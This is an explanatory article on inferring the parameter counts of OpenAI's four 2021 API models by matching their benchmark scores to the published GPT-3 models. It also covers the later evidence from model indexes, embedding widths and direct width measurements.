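# Inferring the sizes of OpenAI's API models from benchmark scores

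## OpenAI's four API models and the eight models in the GPT-3 paper

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its size is usually measured by its parameter count, which is how many numerical weights it learns in training. In 2021 the AI company OpenAI sold access to four language models, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci, but did not disclose any of their parameter counts. That year Leo Gao, a member of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, estimated the four sizes from the models' test scores in a post on the group's blog, *On the Sizes of OpenAI API Models*. The post consists of a paragraph, a table and a two-sentence conclusion.

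OpenAI had already published scores for eight models of known size, so Gao ran the four API models, whose sizes were unknown, on some of the same tests and looked for the closest match. Whether a match indicates a model's size depends on how similar the two sets of models and the two testing methods were.

### Eight models in the paper, four on sale

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which researchers usually call "the GPT-3 paper", introduced GPT-3. It describes eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Strictly speaking, only the largest is GPT-3. Most of the models are roughly twice the size of the one before, but the largest is more than thirteen times the size of the second largest.

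OpenAI trained each of the eight models on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) from a mixture of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. More training text improves a model's scores, and so do more parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less. The amount of training text is the same for all eight, so their scores differ mostly because of size, which makes them useful as reference models. The exact shape of the network matters less. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the number and width of the layers, within a broad range, had little effect on how well a model predicts text. In their own tests, Brown and colleagues found that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly from the smallest model to the largest, so one can estimate a model's size from its score.

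"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports scores for every model in three settings. The model gets no worked examples of the task in the zero-shot setting, one in the one-shot setting, and typically between 10 and 100 in the few-shot setting. Gao's table uses the zero-shot scores, and mixing settings would have made the comparison invalid. On LAMBADA, one of the tasks described below, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% zero-shot and 72.5% one-shot. The 13-billion-parameter model also scored 72.5% zero-shot, so comparing the larger model's one-shot score with the zero-shot scores would have underestimated its size by a factor of about 13.

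None of the eight models could be downloaded. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI instead offered GPT-3 through a commercial API, which let a customer's program send text to OpenAI's servers and get a response back. According to *What's in a Measurement?* (2021), access in mid-2021 was still through a restricted beta, in which registered users could choose among four "engines" of different sizes. The engines' initials run from A to D, from smallest to largest. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) lists the four in order of size but gives no parameter counts.

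*Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau, 2022) lists the version of each API model it tested. All four versions were dated 2020-05-03, the same spring as the GPT-3 paper, which is weak evidence that the API models came out of the same effort as the eight models in that paper. The test results also show that order alone is a weak guide to size, because a single measure can put two models in the wrong order even when one is far larger than the other. When the models turned English questions into database queries, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 2.3% for ada to 5.7% for babbage, 12.6% for curie and 26.3% for davinci. But curie wrote *valid* queries more often than davinci did, 70.9% of the time against 65.0%.

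### Gao, EleutherAI and the evaluation harness

EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord chat server to work on an open replication of GPT-3. In its first year, the group compiled the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and released GPT-Neo in March 2021, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and then the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. InfoQ (2021) quoted a description of the group as a "decentralized grassroots collective of volunteer researchers".

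Knowing the sizes of OpenAI's models helps in judging how other models compare with them. EleutherAI's announcement of GPT-J, for example, compared it with "both GPT-3 6.7B and the Curie model". GPT-3 6.7B was listed in a published table, but nobody outside OpenAI could run it by that name. Anyone with access could run Curie, but its size wasn't public. If Curie was GPT-3 6.7B, GPT-J was about the same size as it, but if Curie was the 13-billion-parameter model, GPT-J was matching a model about twice its size.

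Others wanted the sizes to study scaling, or how abilities grow with model size. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, for instance, used the eight models' benchmark results to project the performance of models that did not yet exist. This method works for the tests in the GPT-3 paper. For tests invented later, outsiders could get GPT-3 scores only through the API, and they couldn't plot those scores against size without knowing the sizes of the API models.

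Guessing the sizes of the API models was risky. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced a 57-subject test that became one of the field's standard benchmarks, reported sound scores for GPT-3 models but matched them to the wrong sizes. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, reprinted those results beside the scores of EleutherAI's next model, "with model sizes corrected".

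Gao made the comparison with EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness (here the evaluation harness), which runs many benchmarks on a language model. Teams that phrase a benchmark's questions differently, or grade the model's output differently, will get different scores from the same model. The harness uses the same phrasing and grading for every model it supports. An early copy of its instructions, kept at Ecosyste.ms, shows that a user could switch models with few changes. For GPT-Neo, the user named the model's files. For OpenAI's models, the user supplied an API key and wrote `--model gpt3 --model_args engine=davinci`. The list of tasks stayed the same.

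OpenAI's own test code was still not public, however. Gao computed the API scores with the harness and copied the reference scores from the GPT-3 paper, so the two sets of scores came from different software. GPT-J's developers warned about the same kind of mixture on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They wrote that such scores may not be directly comparable because of small differences in implementation and in how the zero-shot task is framed.

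### The four tasks

Gao used four benchmarks, all in English. The example items here are invented.

**LAMBADA** tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when the clue is in an earlier sentence. An item might read: "Tom had looked after his neighbour's parrot for two weeks and was tired of its screeching. When the neighbour rang the bell, Tom was glad to hand over the ___." The answer is "parrot". Brown and colleagues point out that in the zero-shot setting a model has no way of knowing that exactly one word is missing, so it also gives some probability to words like "noisy", which would fit if the sentence continued. They also found that a significant minority of the LAMBADA passages were in GPT-3's training text, though their analysis suggested that this had a negligible effect on scores.

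Each **WinoGrande** item is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. Both options are grammatical, but only one makes sense. In "Maria lent Joan an umbrella because ___ had left hers at home", the answer is "Joan". Guessing gets half the items right.

In **HellaSwag**, a model reads the start of a story or a set of instructions and picks one of four possible endings. For example, if a man leans a ladder against a house and carries a bucket up to the gutter, the right ending might be that he scoops out the wet leaves. The wrong endings were selected to fool language models but be easy for people to rule out. People get 95.6% of the questions right, while guessing gets 25%.

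**PIQA** tests physical common sense. Each item gives a goal and two proposed methods, one of which would fail. For example, the goal might be to stop a cutting board from sliding on the counter, and the methods might be to put a damp towel under it or on top of it. Here too, random guessing gets half the items right on average.

### From probabilities to scores

None of these tasks requires the model to write anything. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the string's log-probability, which is zero or negative. The closer it is to zero, the more probable the string.

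LAMBADA yields two figures. Accuracy is the share of passages for which the model's top guess is the right word. Perplexity also takes account of how much probability the right word received. If the model gives the correct final word of passage *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then over *N* passages

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives the right words in three passages probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each right word a probability of 0.25. Lower is better, and a perfect model would score 1. If the third probability falls to 0.001, the perplexity jumps to 20, but accuracy may not change, since the third word was probably not the model's top guess even at 0.125. This sensitivity makes perplexity useful for telling models apart, because small shifts in probability change it even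 when the number of right answers stays the same.

The other three tasks are multiple choice, and the evaluator compares the log-probabilities of the options. In the cutting board example, the prompt is "To stop a cutting board from sliding on the counter,". For simplicity, suppose each word of the answer is one token. Both options begin with "put a damp towel", and the log-probabilities of those four tokens add up to −5.5. The first option ends with "under it", which adds −1.2, for a total of −6.7. The second ends with "on top of it", which adds −2.5, for a total of −8.0. The first option is about 3.7 times as probable, so the evaluator records it as the model's answer, which is correct.

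Longer options are at a disadvantage in this contest, because every further token pulls the total down. There are several remedies, and they can disagree, as they do for these two options:

| Option | Tokens | Characters | Total log-probability | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| put a damp towel under it | 6 | 25 | −6.7 | −1.12 | −0.268 |
| put a damp towel on top of it | 8 | 29 | −8.0 | −1.00 | −0.276 |

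The same model gets the item right when scored by the total or the average per character, but wrong when scored by the average per token.

In a post on normalizing multiple-choice scores, EleutherAI explains that the harness reports two accuracies, one based on each answer's total log-probability and the other on that total divided by the answer's length in bytes (for ordinary English text, characters). For most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI used the average per token instead. The harness omits that version because models split text into tokens differently, so two models that gave every string the same probability could still get different scores. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing models from different makers, but it means that the multiple-choice scores in Gao's table could differ slightly from those in the GPT-3 paper even if curie and one of the paper's eight models were identical.

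These calculations all require the probability the model assigns to a text chosen by the evaluator, which an API that returns only the model's own writing does not provide. The evaluator could ask such a model to name the better option and grade its reply, but a small model from 2020 might well ramble instead of answering, and the evaluator still couldn't compute perplexity.

OpenAI's 2021 API was mainly used to generate text, but it also returned probabilities for the next token. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* records that it returned them for only the 100 most likely tokens, so an unusual word in the middle of an option could easily be missing. Another project's code on Hugging Face gets around this limit. It sends the whole text as the prompt, sets the number of new tokens to zero so that the model generates nothing, and asks the API to echo the prompt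 with the log-probabilities of its tokens. An option's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, leaving out those of the question.

*Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) covers curie and davinci but leaves out two later models, GPT-4 and a newer version of GPT-3.5, because they could not return probabilities.

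## How the scores were matched to sizes

Gao put all the scores in one table on EleutherAI's blog, with each API model next to the GPT-3 models it most resembles. Better performance means lower perplexity and higher scores on the four accuracy measures.

| Model | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 125M | 33.7% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 18.6 |
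| GPT-3 350M | 43.6% | 70.2% | 52.1% | 54.3% | 9.09 |
| ada | 43.4% | 70.5% | 52.9% | 51.6% | 9.95 |
| GPT-3 760M | 51.0% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 6.53 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 54.7% | 75.1% | 58.7% | 63.6% | 5.44 |
| babbage | 54.5% | 75.5% | 59.0% | 62.4% | 5.58 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 62.8% | 75.6% | 62.3% | 67.1% | 4.60 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 67.4% | 78.0% | 64.5% | 70.3% | 4.00 |
| curie | 68.5% | 77.9% | 65.6% | 68.5% | 4.00 |
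| GPT-3 13B | 70.9% | 78.5% | 67.9% | 72.5% | 3.56 |
| GPT-3 175B | 78.9% | 81.0% | 70.2% | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| davinci | 78.1% | 80.4% | 70.2% | 74.8% | 2.97 |

All 40 GPT-3 figures agree with the zero-shot results in the appendix to Brown and colleagues' paper. The paper is inconsistent about one of them, the largest model's zero-shot PIQA score, which is 81.0% in the text and appendix but 80.5% in a summary table. Davinci scored 80.4%, so it matches the largest model either way.

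Ada scores within 0.3 points of the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model on HellaSwag and PIQA. It does worse than that model on LAMBADA, but is still much closer to it than to the next smaller model, which has a perplexity of 18.6. WinoGrande can't separate the two smallest GPT-3 models, which score 52.0% and 52.1%, barely better than guessing.

Babbage's scores are close to those of the 1.3-billion-parameter model on every measure. The 2.7-billion-parameter model has almost the same PIQA score as babbage but scores 8.3 points higher on HellaSwag.

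Curie has the same perplexity as the 6.7-billion-parameter model, to two decimal places. Their accuracies match less closely. Curie scores 1.1 points higher on both WinoGrande and HellaSwag, and 1.8 points lower on LAMBADA.

Davinci has the same WinoGrande score as the 175-billion-parameter model and a nearly identical perplexity. The 13-billion-parameter model scores 7.2 points lower than davinci on HellaSwag.

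### Gao's caveats

Gao gave two reasons why the numbers don't match exactly. EleutherAI and OpenAI had implemented the tasks slightly differently, and OpenAI was "probably fine tuning" its API models all the time. Fine-tuning is further training, which changes the values of a model's weights but usually not their number. Gao called the match "pretty suggestive" but not "ironclad evidence".

Benchmark scores can depend heavily on how the evaluation is implemented. In 2022 Black and colleagues published a later run of the evaluation harness on the same four API models. The LAMBADA and WinoGrande scores were within a point of Gao's, but the HellaSwag scores were far lower, at 35.9% for ada, 42.9% for babbage, 50.5% for curie and 59.2% for davinci. This is most likely because Gao used the harness's length-adjusted accuracy and Black and colleagues used unadjusted accuracy.

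OpenAI also adjusted its scores for length, so Gao's adjusted scores are the fairer comparison. With the unadjusted scores, the nearest GPT-3 models on HellaSwag would be those with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which would reduce Davinci's estimated size by a factor of 65. LAMBADA perplexity doesn't involve this length adjustment, and matching on it gives the same four size estimates as Gao's.

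There is less evidence about fine-tuning. EleutherAI's *tuning on eval harness* trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo for 1,100 more steps on every harness task that had training data. The author expected large gains but, judging by eye, found neither version better overall. The tuned model did much better on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Since even training on the benchmark tasks had mixed effects, light fine-tuning for other purposes probably wouldn't make a model look several times its real size. But this was one experiment on one model, and OpenAI's fine-tuning may have been heavier.

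### The nearest published size

Gao did not say how close a score had to be to count as a match. A simple test is to assign each of the 20 API scores to the GPT-3 model with the nearest score on the same measure. (This calculation and those that follow are not Gao's.) Eighteen of the 20 assignments agree with Gao's sizes. The exceptions are:

- babbage on PIQA, where 75.5% is nearer to the 2.7-billion-parameter model's 75.6% than to the 1.3-billion-parameter model's 75.1%;
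- curie on LAMBADA accuracy, where 68.5% is nearer to the 2.7-billion-parameter model's 67.1% than to the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 70.3%.

Curie's exception looks like part of a pattern, because all four API models scored lower on LAMBADA accuracy than the GPT-3 models that Gao matched them to: ada by 2.7 points, babbage by 1.2, curie by 1.8 and davinci by 1.4. Random errors would probably have gone in both directions. The other three models fell short by 1.8 points on average, and adding that to curie's score gives 70.3%, the same as the 6.7-billion-parameter model. In the later run by Black and colleagues, all four API models again scored lower, by between 1.0 and 2.8 points, but curie's 69.3% was nearest to the 6.7-billion-parameter model without any correction.

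The passages are probably not the cause, since EleutherAI notes that the harness used OpenAI's version of LAMBADA. Perplexity doesn't show the same pattern. Ada and babbage are slightly worse than their matches, curie is level and davinci is slightly better. The models therefore seem to give the right words about as much probability as they should, which suggests that the two tests count right answers differently.

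The two evaluations may have searched for the model's top guess differently. For tasks where a model writes out its answer, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which tracks several partial answers and picks the best one at the end. The harness checks whether each token of the right word is the most probable next token. When a word consists of several tokens, beam search can find it even if its first token was only the second choice. This would explain a small, steady shortfall, but Brown and colleagues don't say whether they used beam search for LAMBADA.

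### Which tasks can tell sizes apart

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so a score is partly luck. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model's score on a different set of similar questions would usually fall within two standard errors of its true ability. Brown and colleagues used a set of 10,042 HellaSwag questions. Curie got 68.5% of them right, so the standard error of its score is √(0.685 × 0.315 / 10,042), or about 0.46 percentage points.

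Choosing the nearest score gives the wrong size when the error is more than half the gap between the scores of two neighbouring GPT-3 models. The eight models form seven pairs of neighbours, and the last column of this table counts a pair as separated if half the gap between its scores is at least two standard errors.

| Task | Questions | Standard error (points) | Gap, 1.3B to 2.7B | Gap, 6.7B to 13B | Gap, 13B to 175B | Pairs separated |
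|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4–0.5 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 7 of 7 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 5,153 | 0.6–0.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6 of 7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 of 7 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0 of 7 |

HellaSwag therefore carries most of the weight among the accuracies. LAMBADA has enough questions, but the steady shortfall described above is as large as half the gap between some neighbours. PIQA has too few questions and changes too little with size, which Brown and colleagues also remarked on. The gap that put babbage nearer to the wrong model is half a point, or about nine questions. WinoGrande agrees with Gao on all four models, but on its own it could not reliably separate any model from its neighbour. (The formula does not apply to perplexity, which is not a proportion.)

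Luck in the choice of questions can't explain every difference, though, because Gao and OpenAI tested their models on the same benchmarks. If curie were exactly the 6.7-billion-parameter model and the two tests were identical, the scores would match however few questions there were. Curie's 1.1-point lead on HellaSwag must come from a difference in the test or in the model, as Gao's caveats allow.

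### If the API models are not among the eight

So far, the only possible answers have been the eight published sizes. If OpenAI had trained other models for the API, their sizes could lie in between. One can estimate such a size by drawing a straight line between the two GPT-3 models on either side of a score, with size on a logarithmic scale. If a model scores *s*, and the neighbours with *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub> parameters score *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the estimate is

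$$N = N_1\left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)^{(s-s_1)/(s_2-s_1)}$$

On LAMBADA accuracy, davinci's 74.8% is 62% of the way from the 13-billion-parameter model's 72.5% to the 175-billion-parameter model's 76.2%. That gives 13 × 13.46<sup>0.62</sup>, or about 65 billion parameters. The same calculation for all 20 scores gives these estimates, in billions of parameters:

| Model | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
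|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| babbage | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| curie | 8.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| davinci | 135 | 94 | 175 | 65 | over 175 |

The estimates for ada are close together, and those for babbage and curie vary by a factor of about two. For davinci, they range from 65 billion to more than 175 billion parameters, mainly because the two largest GPT-3 models are so far apart in size that a small change in score between them means a large change in estimated size. For example, if the largest model's true PIQA score is 80.5% instead of 81.0%, davinci's PIQA estimate rises from 94 billion to about 154 billion.

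The firm answer of 175 billion parameters therefore depends on assuming that davinci is one of the eight GPT-3 models. If it is, there is little doubt about its size, because the only nearby alternative is the 13-billion-parameter model, and davinci beats that model on HellaSwag by more than 17 standard errors. Without the assumption, the scores show only that davinci performs like a GPT-3 model with between 65 billion and perhaps 200 billion parameters.

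The table gives some support for the assumption. All four API models have HellaSwag scores within 1.1 points of a published score. If their sizes were unrelated to the eight, their scores could have fallen anywhere between 33.7% and 78.9%, and only about a third of that range is within 1.1 points of a published score. Four scores placed at random in the range would all be that close a little over 1% of the time. This figure is rough, and it comes from the task that separates sizes best.

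Matching is much less precise when the reference models come from another developer. Black and colleagues also ran the harness on the FairSeq models, which researchers at Meta had trained at six sizes between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Both sets of scores came from the same software, so differences in implementation can't affect the comparison. On the same four tasks, ada always scores closest to the 355-million-parameter FairSeq model, which effectively agrees with Gao's answer, but babbage scores closest to the 1.3-billion model on two tasks and the 2.7-billion model on the other two. Curie scores closest to the 2.7-billion model on HellaSwag, the 6.7-billion model on WinoGrande and the 13-billion model on LAMBADA and PIQA. Davinci beats all six models on every task, so this comparison can't give an upper limit for its size.

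### A rival set of sizes

A user listed different sizes in *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum: 2.7 billion parameters for ada, 6.7 billion for babbage, 13 billion for curie and 175 billion for davinci. The user took them from *GPT3-to-plan* (2021), a paper about using GPT-3 to extract step-by-step plans from written documents. The paper gives the sizes in one sentence, citing Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper, and does not test them. Brown and colleagues describe models of those four sizes but don't say which models OpenAI sold through the API. Assuming that OpenAI sold its four largest models would produce the same list.

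Both lists give davinci the same size, so the other three models have to decide between them. On HellaSwag, the scores compare as follows:

| API model | Its score | GPT-3 model of Gao's size | GPT-3 model of the rival size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 43.4% | 43.6% (350M) | 62.8% (2.7B) |
| babbage | 54.5% | 54.7% (1.3B) | 67.4% (6.7B) |
| curie | 68.5% | 67.4% (6.7B) | 70.9% (13B) |

Ada scores 19.4 points below the 2.7-billion-parameter model, nearly 40 times the standard error. If the API models belong to the published family, this gap rules out the rival list. The list's size for curie is the only one that comes close, and curie scores nearer to the 6.7-billion-parameter model than to the 13-billion-parameter one on all five measures.

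In the run by Black and colleagues, ada scored 35.9% on HellaSwag, while the 2.7-billion-parameter FairSeq model scored 49.3% and the 355-million-parameter one scored 38.0%. The list could still be right if ada came from outside the family and OpenAI had trained it badly, but ada would have to be a very poor model for its size.

On the forum, another user replied with Gao's four sizes, and the first user accepted the correction.

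## What later evidence confirmed, and how the figures were used

OpenAI later published sizes for three of the four models on a documentation page called "Model index for researchers", which matched the models in its research papers with the models it sold. OpenAI has since removed the page, but the forum user who asked about the rival sizes had copied the entries for the GPT-3 paper into the thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, where they remain. The entries list davinci at 175 billion parameters, curie at 6.7 billion and babbage at 1 billion, and pair each with a GPT-3 model of the same stated size.

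OpenAI's index described these API models as the "most proximate" to the ones in the paper, which is weaker than calling them the same models. The forum user wondered whether their sizes could still be very different. That is very unlikely for curie. If it had 13 billion parameters, the figure in the rival list, the closest model in the paper would have been the 13-billion-parameter one, and OpenAI would have listed that instead.

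The babbage entry is less exact. The paper has no model with 1 billion parameters, but it has models with 760 million and 1.3 billion, which both round to that figure. Babbage's scores in Gao's table clearly fit the larger size better.

Ada is missing from these entries. *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models* (2023) gives 1 billion parameters for babbage, 6.7 billion for curie and 175 billion for davinci, but also lists ada's size as "unknown".

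### The embedding models

In January 2022 OpenAI began selling embedding models under the names ada, babbage, curie and davinci. An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, a page for its cloud customers, gives the vector lengths as 1,024 numbers for ada, 2,048 for babbage, 4,096 for curie and 12,288 for davinci.

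Those four lengths also appear in the GPT-3 paper as hidden widths. A hidden width is the length of the vector that a language model passes from layer to layer for each token. Brown and colleagues list widths of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 12,288 for the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which are Gao's four sizes in order.

*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI made its embedding models. OpenAI started with the pretrained models from the GPT-3 paper and trained them further on pairs of neighbouring passages. This further training did not change the models' width. To embed a text, OpenAI adds a marker at the end and takes the last layer's vector for that marker, so the embedding's length equals the model's width.

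This evidence is indirect, because Gao tested the models that complete text, not the embedding models. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) calls the embedding models "descendants of GPT-3" but doesn't say that the one named ada descends from the text model named ada. Neelakantan and colleagues call their four sizes S, M, L and XL and don't use the API names. OpenAI could have used the four API names simply as grades, from cheapest to best. It seems to have used "ada" that way in December 2022, when it replaced the older embedding models with a single new one, text-embedding-ada-002. According to a reply in the forum thread, the new model's vectors had a different length from those of earlier GPT models.

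### Direct measurements of ada and babbage

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) closed part of this gap in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by measuring the widths of the text models themselves through the API. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, spending about $1 and $2 on queries, respectively. OpenAI confirmed that both numbers were exact.

Carlini and colleagues attacked only models for which OpenAI had given permission in advance, and those did not include curie or davinci. They also use "size" to mean hidden width, so OpenAI's confirmation of the "size" does not cover the parameter count. They mention Gao's post as an earlier attempt to recover model sizes from benchmark performance.

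The embedding lengths are the best available evidence for the size of ada, which is missing from the index entries. For curie and davinci, the index is the best evidence, and the embedding lengths support it. Both sources also cover babbage.

### From width to parameter count

Most of a GPT-3 model's weights are in its layers. If the hidden width is *d*, each layer has four attention matrices with *d* × *d* weights each, which let the model combine information from different tokens. It also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. This part widens the vector to 4*d* numbers and then narrows it again, using two matrices with 4*d*<sup>2</sup> weights each. That makes 12*d*<sup>2</sup> weights per layer. The model also stores one vector of length *d* for every token in its vocabulary (the token embeddings). With *L* layers and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the parameter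 count is approximately

$$N \approx 12Ld^2 + Vd$$

GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 therefore has 12 × 24 × 1,024<sup>2</sup>, or about 302 million, weights in its layers and 51 million in its token embeddings, for a total of 353 million. The same calculation for all four sizes, in millions of parameters, comes within 1% of the detailed counts in the appendix to the GPT-3 paper:

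| API model | Width | Layers in the matching GPT-3 model | Weights in layers | Token embeddings | Total | Count in the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 24 | 302 | 51 | 353 | 356 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 24 | 1,208 | 103 | 1,311 | 1,320 |
| curie | 4,096 | 32 | 6,442 | 206 | 6,648 | 6,660 |
| davinci | 12,288 | 96 | 173,946 | 618 | 174,564 | 174,600 |

The formula also accounts for an apparent disagreement with Gao's figures. Neelakantan and colleagues report embedding models with 300 million, 1.2 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the first three counts are slightly lower than Gao's. Those three counts match the number of weights in the layers alone, so OpenAI probably left out the token embeddings.

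The eight models in the GPT-3 paper all have different widths: 768, 1,024, 1,536, 2,048, 2,560, 4,096, 5,140 and 12,288. (The 5,140 is probably a misprint for 5,120, which fits the paper's parameter count better.) If an API model is one of the eight, its width identifies it. On the rival list, ada would have a width of 2,560 and babbage 4,096, but the measurements by Carlini and colleagues rule out both.

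Width alone does not determine the size of a model from outside the GPT-3 family, because size also depends on the number of layers, which nobody outside OpenAI measured. A model as wide as ada would have about 200 million parameters with 12 layers and about 655 million with 48. Interpolating between the published benchmark scores narrowed ada's size to 280 to 390 million parameters, which at a width of 1,024 means roughly 19 to 27 layers. The GPT-3 paper lists 24 layers for its model of that width, which is within this range.

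The same reasoning is less useful for davinci. Its scores allowed a range of 65 to 200 billion parameters. Each layer of width 12,288 has 1.8 billion weights, so that range corresponds to about 36 to 110 layers. The figure of 175 billion depends more on the index than on the scores or the width.

Two further details on Microsoft's page suggest that the API models came from the paper's family. The page lists October 2019 as the end of the training data for all four text models, and Brown and colleagues used web pages from 2016 to 2019. It also lists a maximum request of 2,049 tokens for each model, one more than the 2,048-token context window of every model in the paper. Neither detail would be surprising in other OpenAI models of the same period, so they add only a little evidence.

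### Papers that used the figures

In April 2022, Black and colleagues used all four of Gao's size estimates to compare EleutherAI's models with OpenAI's, and noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the estimates.

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) uses babbage, curie and EleutherAI's 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo as baselines. It takes babbage to have 1.3 billion parameters and curie 6.7 billion, citing Gao and its own comparison of computed scores with published ones, which partly replicates Gao's test. If babbage is the same size as GPT-Neo, a difference between their scores must come from something else, such as the training text. The paper also warns that there is "no way to make sure" that babbage and curie are the models in the GPT-3 paper, and that readers should be cautious about the amount of training text it lists for them.

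*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can use a new word after being given its definition. In one item, the model gets a definition of the invented verb "to plest" (to be scared of something) and reads that city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because they "plested" violence. It must work out who "they" are. The paper compares OpenAI's four models with three sizes of PaLM, a Google model, so it needed parameter counts for both. The OpenAI counts, which the paper labels as estimates, come from a blog post and match Gao's.

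With those sizes, the two companies' models can go in one list. These are the scores on the items adapted from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of pronoun puzzles, when each model had five worked examples:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 350M | 50.2% |
| babbage | 1.3B | 54.4% |
| curie | 6.7B | 59.9% |
| PaLM 8B | 8B | 59.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 62B | 70.3% |
| davinci | 175B | 72.9% |
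| PaLM 540B | 540B | 78.6% |

Random guessing scores 50%. Accuracy almost always rises with model size, even across companies. This doesn't test Gao's size estimates, because accuracy would rise just as smoothly with the rival estimates. The paper's main text gives the models' range as 3 billion to 540 billion parameters, but its own estimates put ada and babbage below 3 billion.

### Carrying sizes over by name

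OpenAI reused the four names for new models, which made it easy to assume that a new davinci was as large as the old one. Rajkumar and colleagues quoted Gao's sizes and extended them to Codex, OpenAI's models for writing computer code. They presumed that davinci-codex was the same size as davinci. Cushman-codex had a new name, so they could only guess that it was about the size of curie, and they told readers not to rely on either guess. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) gives a Codex-cushman model 12 billion parameters. If that figure is right and the model is the same one, the guess for cushman-codex was too low by a factor of almost two.

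The most consequential case was text-davinci-002. Its name suggested a new version of OpenAI's earlier text-davinci-001, which was GPT-3 with additional training to follow instructions. The model index listed text-davinci-002 under "GPT-3.5", a series name OpenAI had not previously made public. Until then, outsiders testing the model had no way of knowing that it was no longer GPT-3.

Text-davinci-002 differed from davinci in more than name. According to *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, it started from a model OpenAI had trained on a mixture of code and ordinary text. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), citing the model index as of January 2023, identifies the starting model as code-davinci-002. Microsoft's page lists text-davinci-002's training data as ending in June 2021, 20 months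 later than davinci's, and its maximum request as 4,097 tokens, about twice davinci's.

The evidence for davinci's size therefore does not apply to text-davinci-002. The newer model may well have had 175 billion parameters too, but that would need separate evidence. Gao's method could not have provided it, because the eight reference models had different training data, and a better-trained model looks larger than it is.

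Assuming that a newer model is the same size as an older one with the same name can distort a study of scaling. *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models* compares ada, babbage and curie from GPT-3 with a davinci model that it labels GPT-3.5 and lists at 175 billion parameters. On the simplest problems, curie scored 15.5 points above chance and the davinci model 26.3. That jump may come partly from size and partly from the newer training, and the comparison can't separate the two.

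Similar model names also caused confusion. A footnote in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* says that babbage and curie had been renamed text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001. OpenAI's later retirement notice lists all four as separate models. The two with the "text-" prefix were versions trained to follow instructions, which were probably the same sizes as the originals but may have scored differently.

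### Retirement of the four models

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire ada, babbage, curie and davinci on January 4, 2024, together with the older embedding models. Carlini and colleagues list ada and babbage among the models still available on January 1. Microsoft allowed existing customers to keep using the embedding models until June 14, 2024.

OpenAI said it would automatically redirect requests for the old ada and babbage models to a new model, babbage-002, and requests for curie and davinci to another, davinci-002. Anyone who reran Gao's test with `engine=davinci` after the switch could have got plausible scores for the wrong model without seeing an error.

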